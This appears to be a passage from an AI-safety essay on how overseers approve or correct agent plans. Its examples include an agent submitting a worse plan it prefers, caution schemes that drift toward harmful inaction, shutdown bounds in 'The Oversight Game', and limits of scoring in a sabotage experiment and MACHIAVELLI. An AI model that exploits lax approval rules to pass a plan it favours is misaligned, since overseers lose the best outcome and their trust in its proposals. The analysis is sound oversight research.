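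When doing nothing would be very bad, an overseer who approves any improvement can let a bad plan through, but one who holds out for a better plan risks getting none. In the four-plan example, if doing nothing is worth −20, perhaps because a server is about to fail, then every plan is better than doing nothing, even D, which is worth −3. The agent will submit D because it prefers that plan, and an overseer who approves any plan that is better than doing nothing will approve it. Regret is 12, although the overseer has gained 17 compared with doing nothing. An overseer who required a positive value would get A instead, but if D were the only plan available, that overseer would reject it and end up 17 worse off than with D.

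Calibrated caution can fail badly here because its proof assumes the baseline is harmless. If the baseline does harm more often than the target allows, each failure raises $\lambda$ and pushes the system further towards the baseline. Once $\lambda$ passes $\bar\lambda$, the system takes the baseline every time, and $\lambda$ keeps rising on average. The Oversight Game, by Overman and Bayati, has a similar limit. It proves that oversight reduces task performance by only a bounded amount if each correction is nearly as good as the agent's own action. When the correction is a shutdown, the bound applies only if shutting down is nearly the best thing to do.

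One remedy is to prepare a better default than doing nothing, such as switching to a backup server or calling an engineer. The smallest patch in the sabotage experiment was a default of this kind, since it still solved 12 percent of the problems. But that experiment counted only sabotage as a loss, so leaving a problem unsolved was not penalized, even if the problem was a bug that was losing customers' data.

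The MACHIAVELLI experiment used another remedy: it counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful action available, so the agent wasn't blamed when every choice was bad. This works because the game lists all the choices, usually about five. An agent repairing a failing server has no such list. If the only options considered are plan D and doing nothing, D counts as the least harmful, and the measured loss is zero even though plans A, B and C would all have been harmless.
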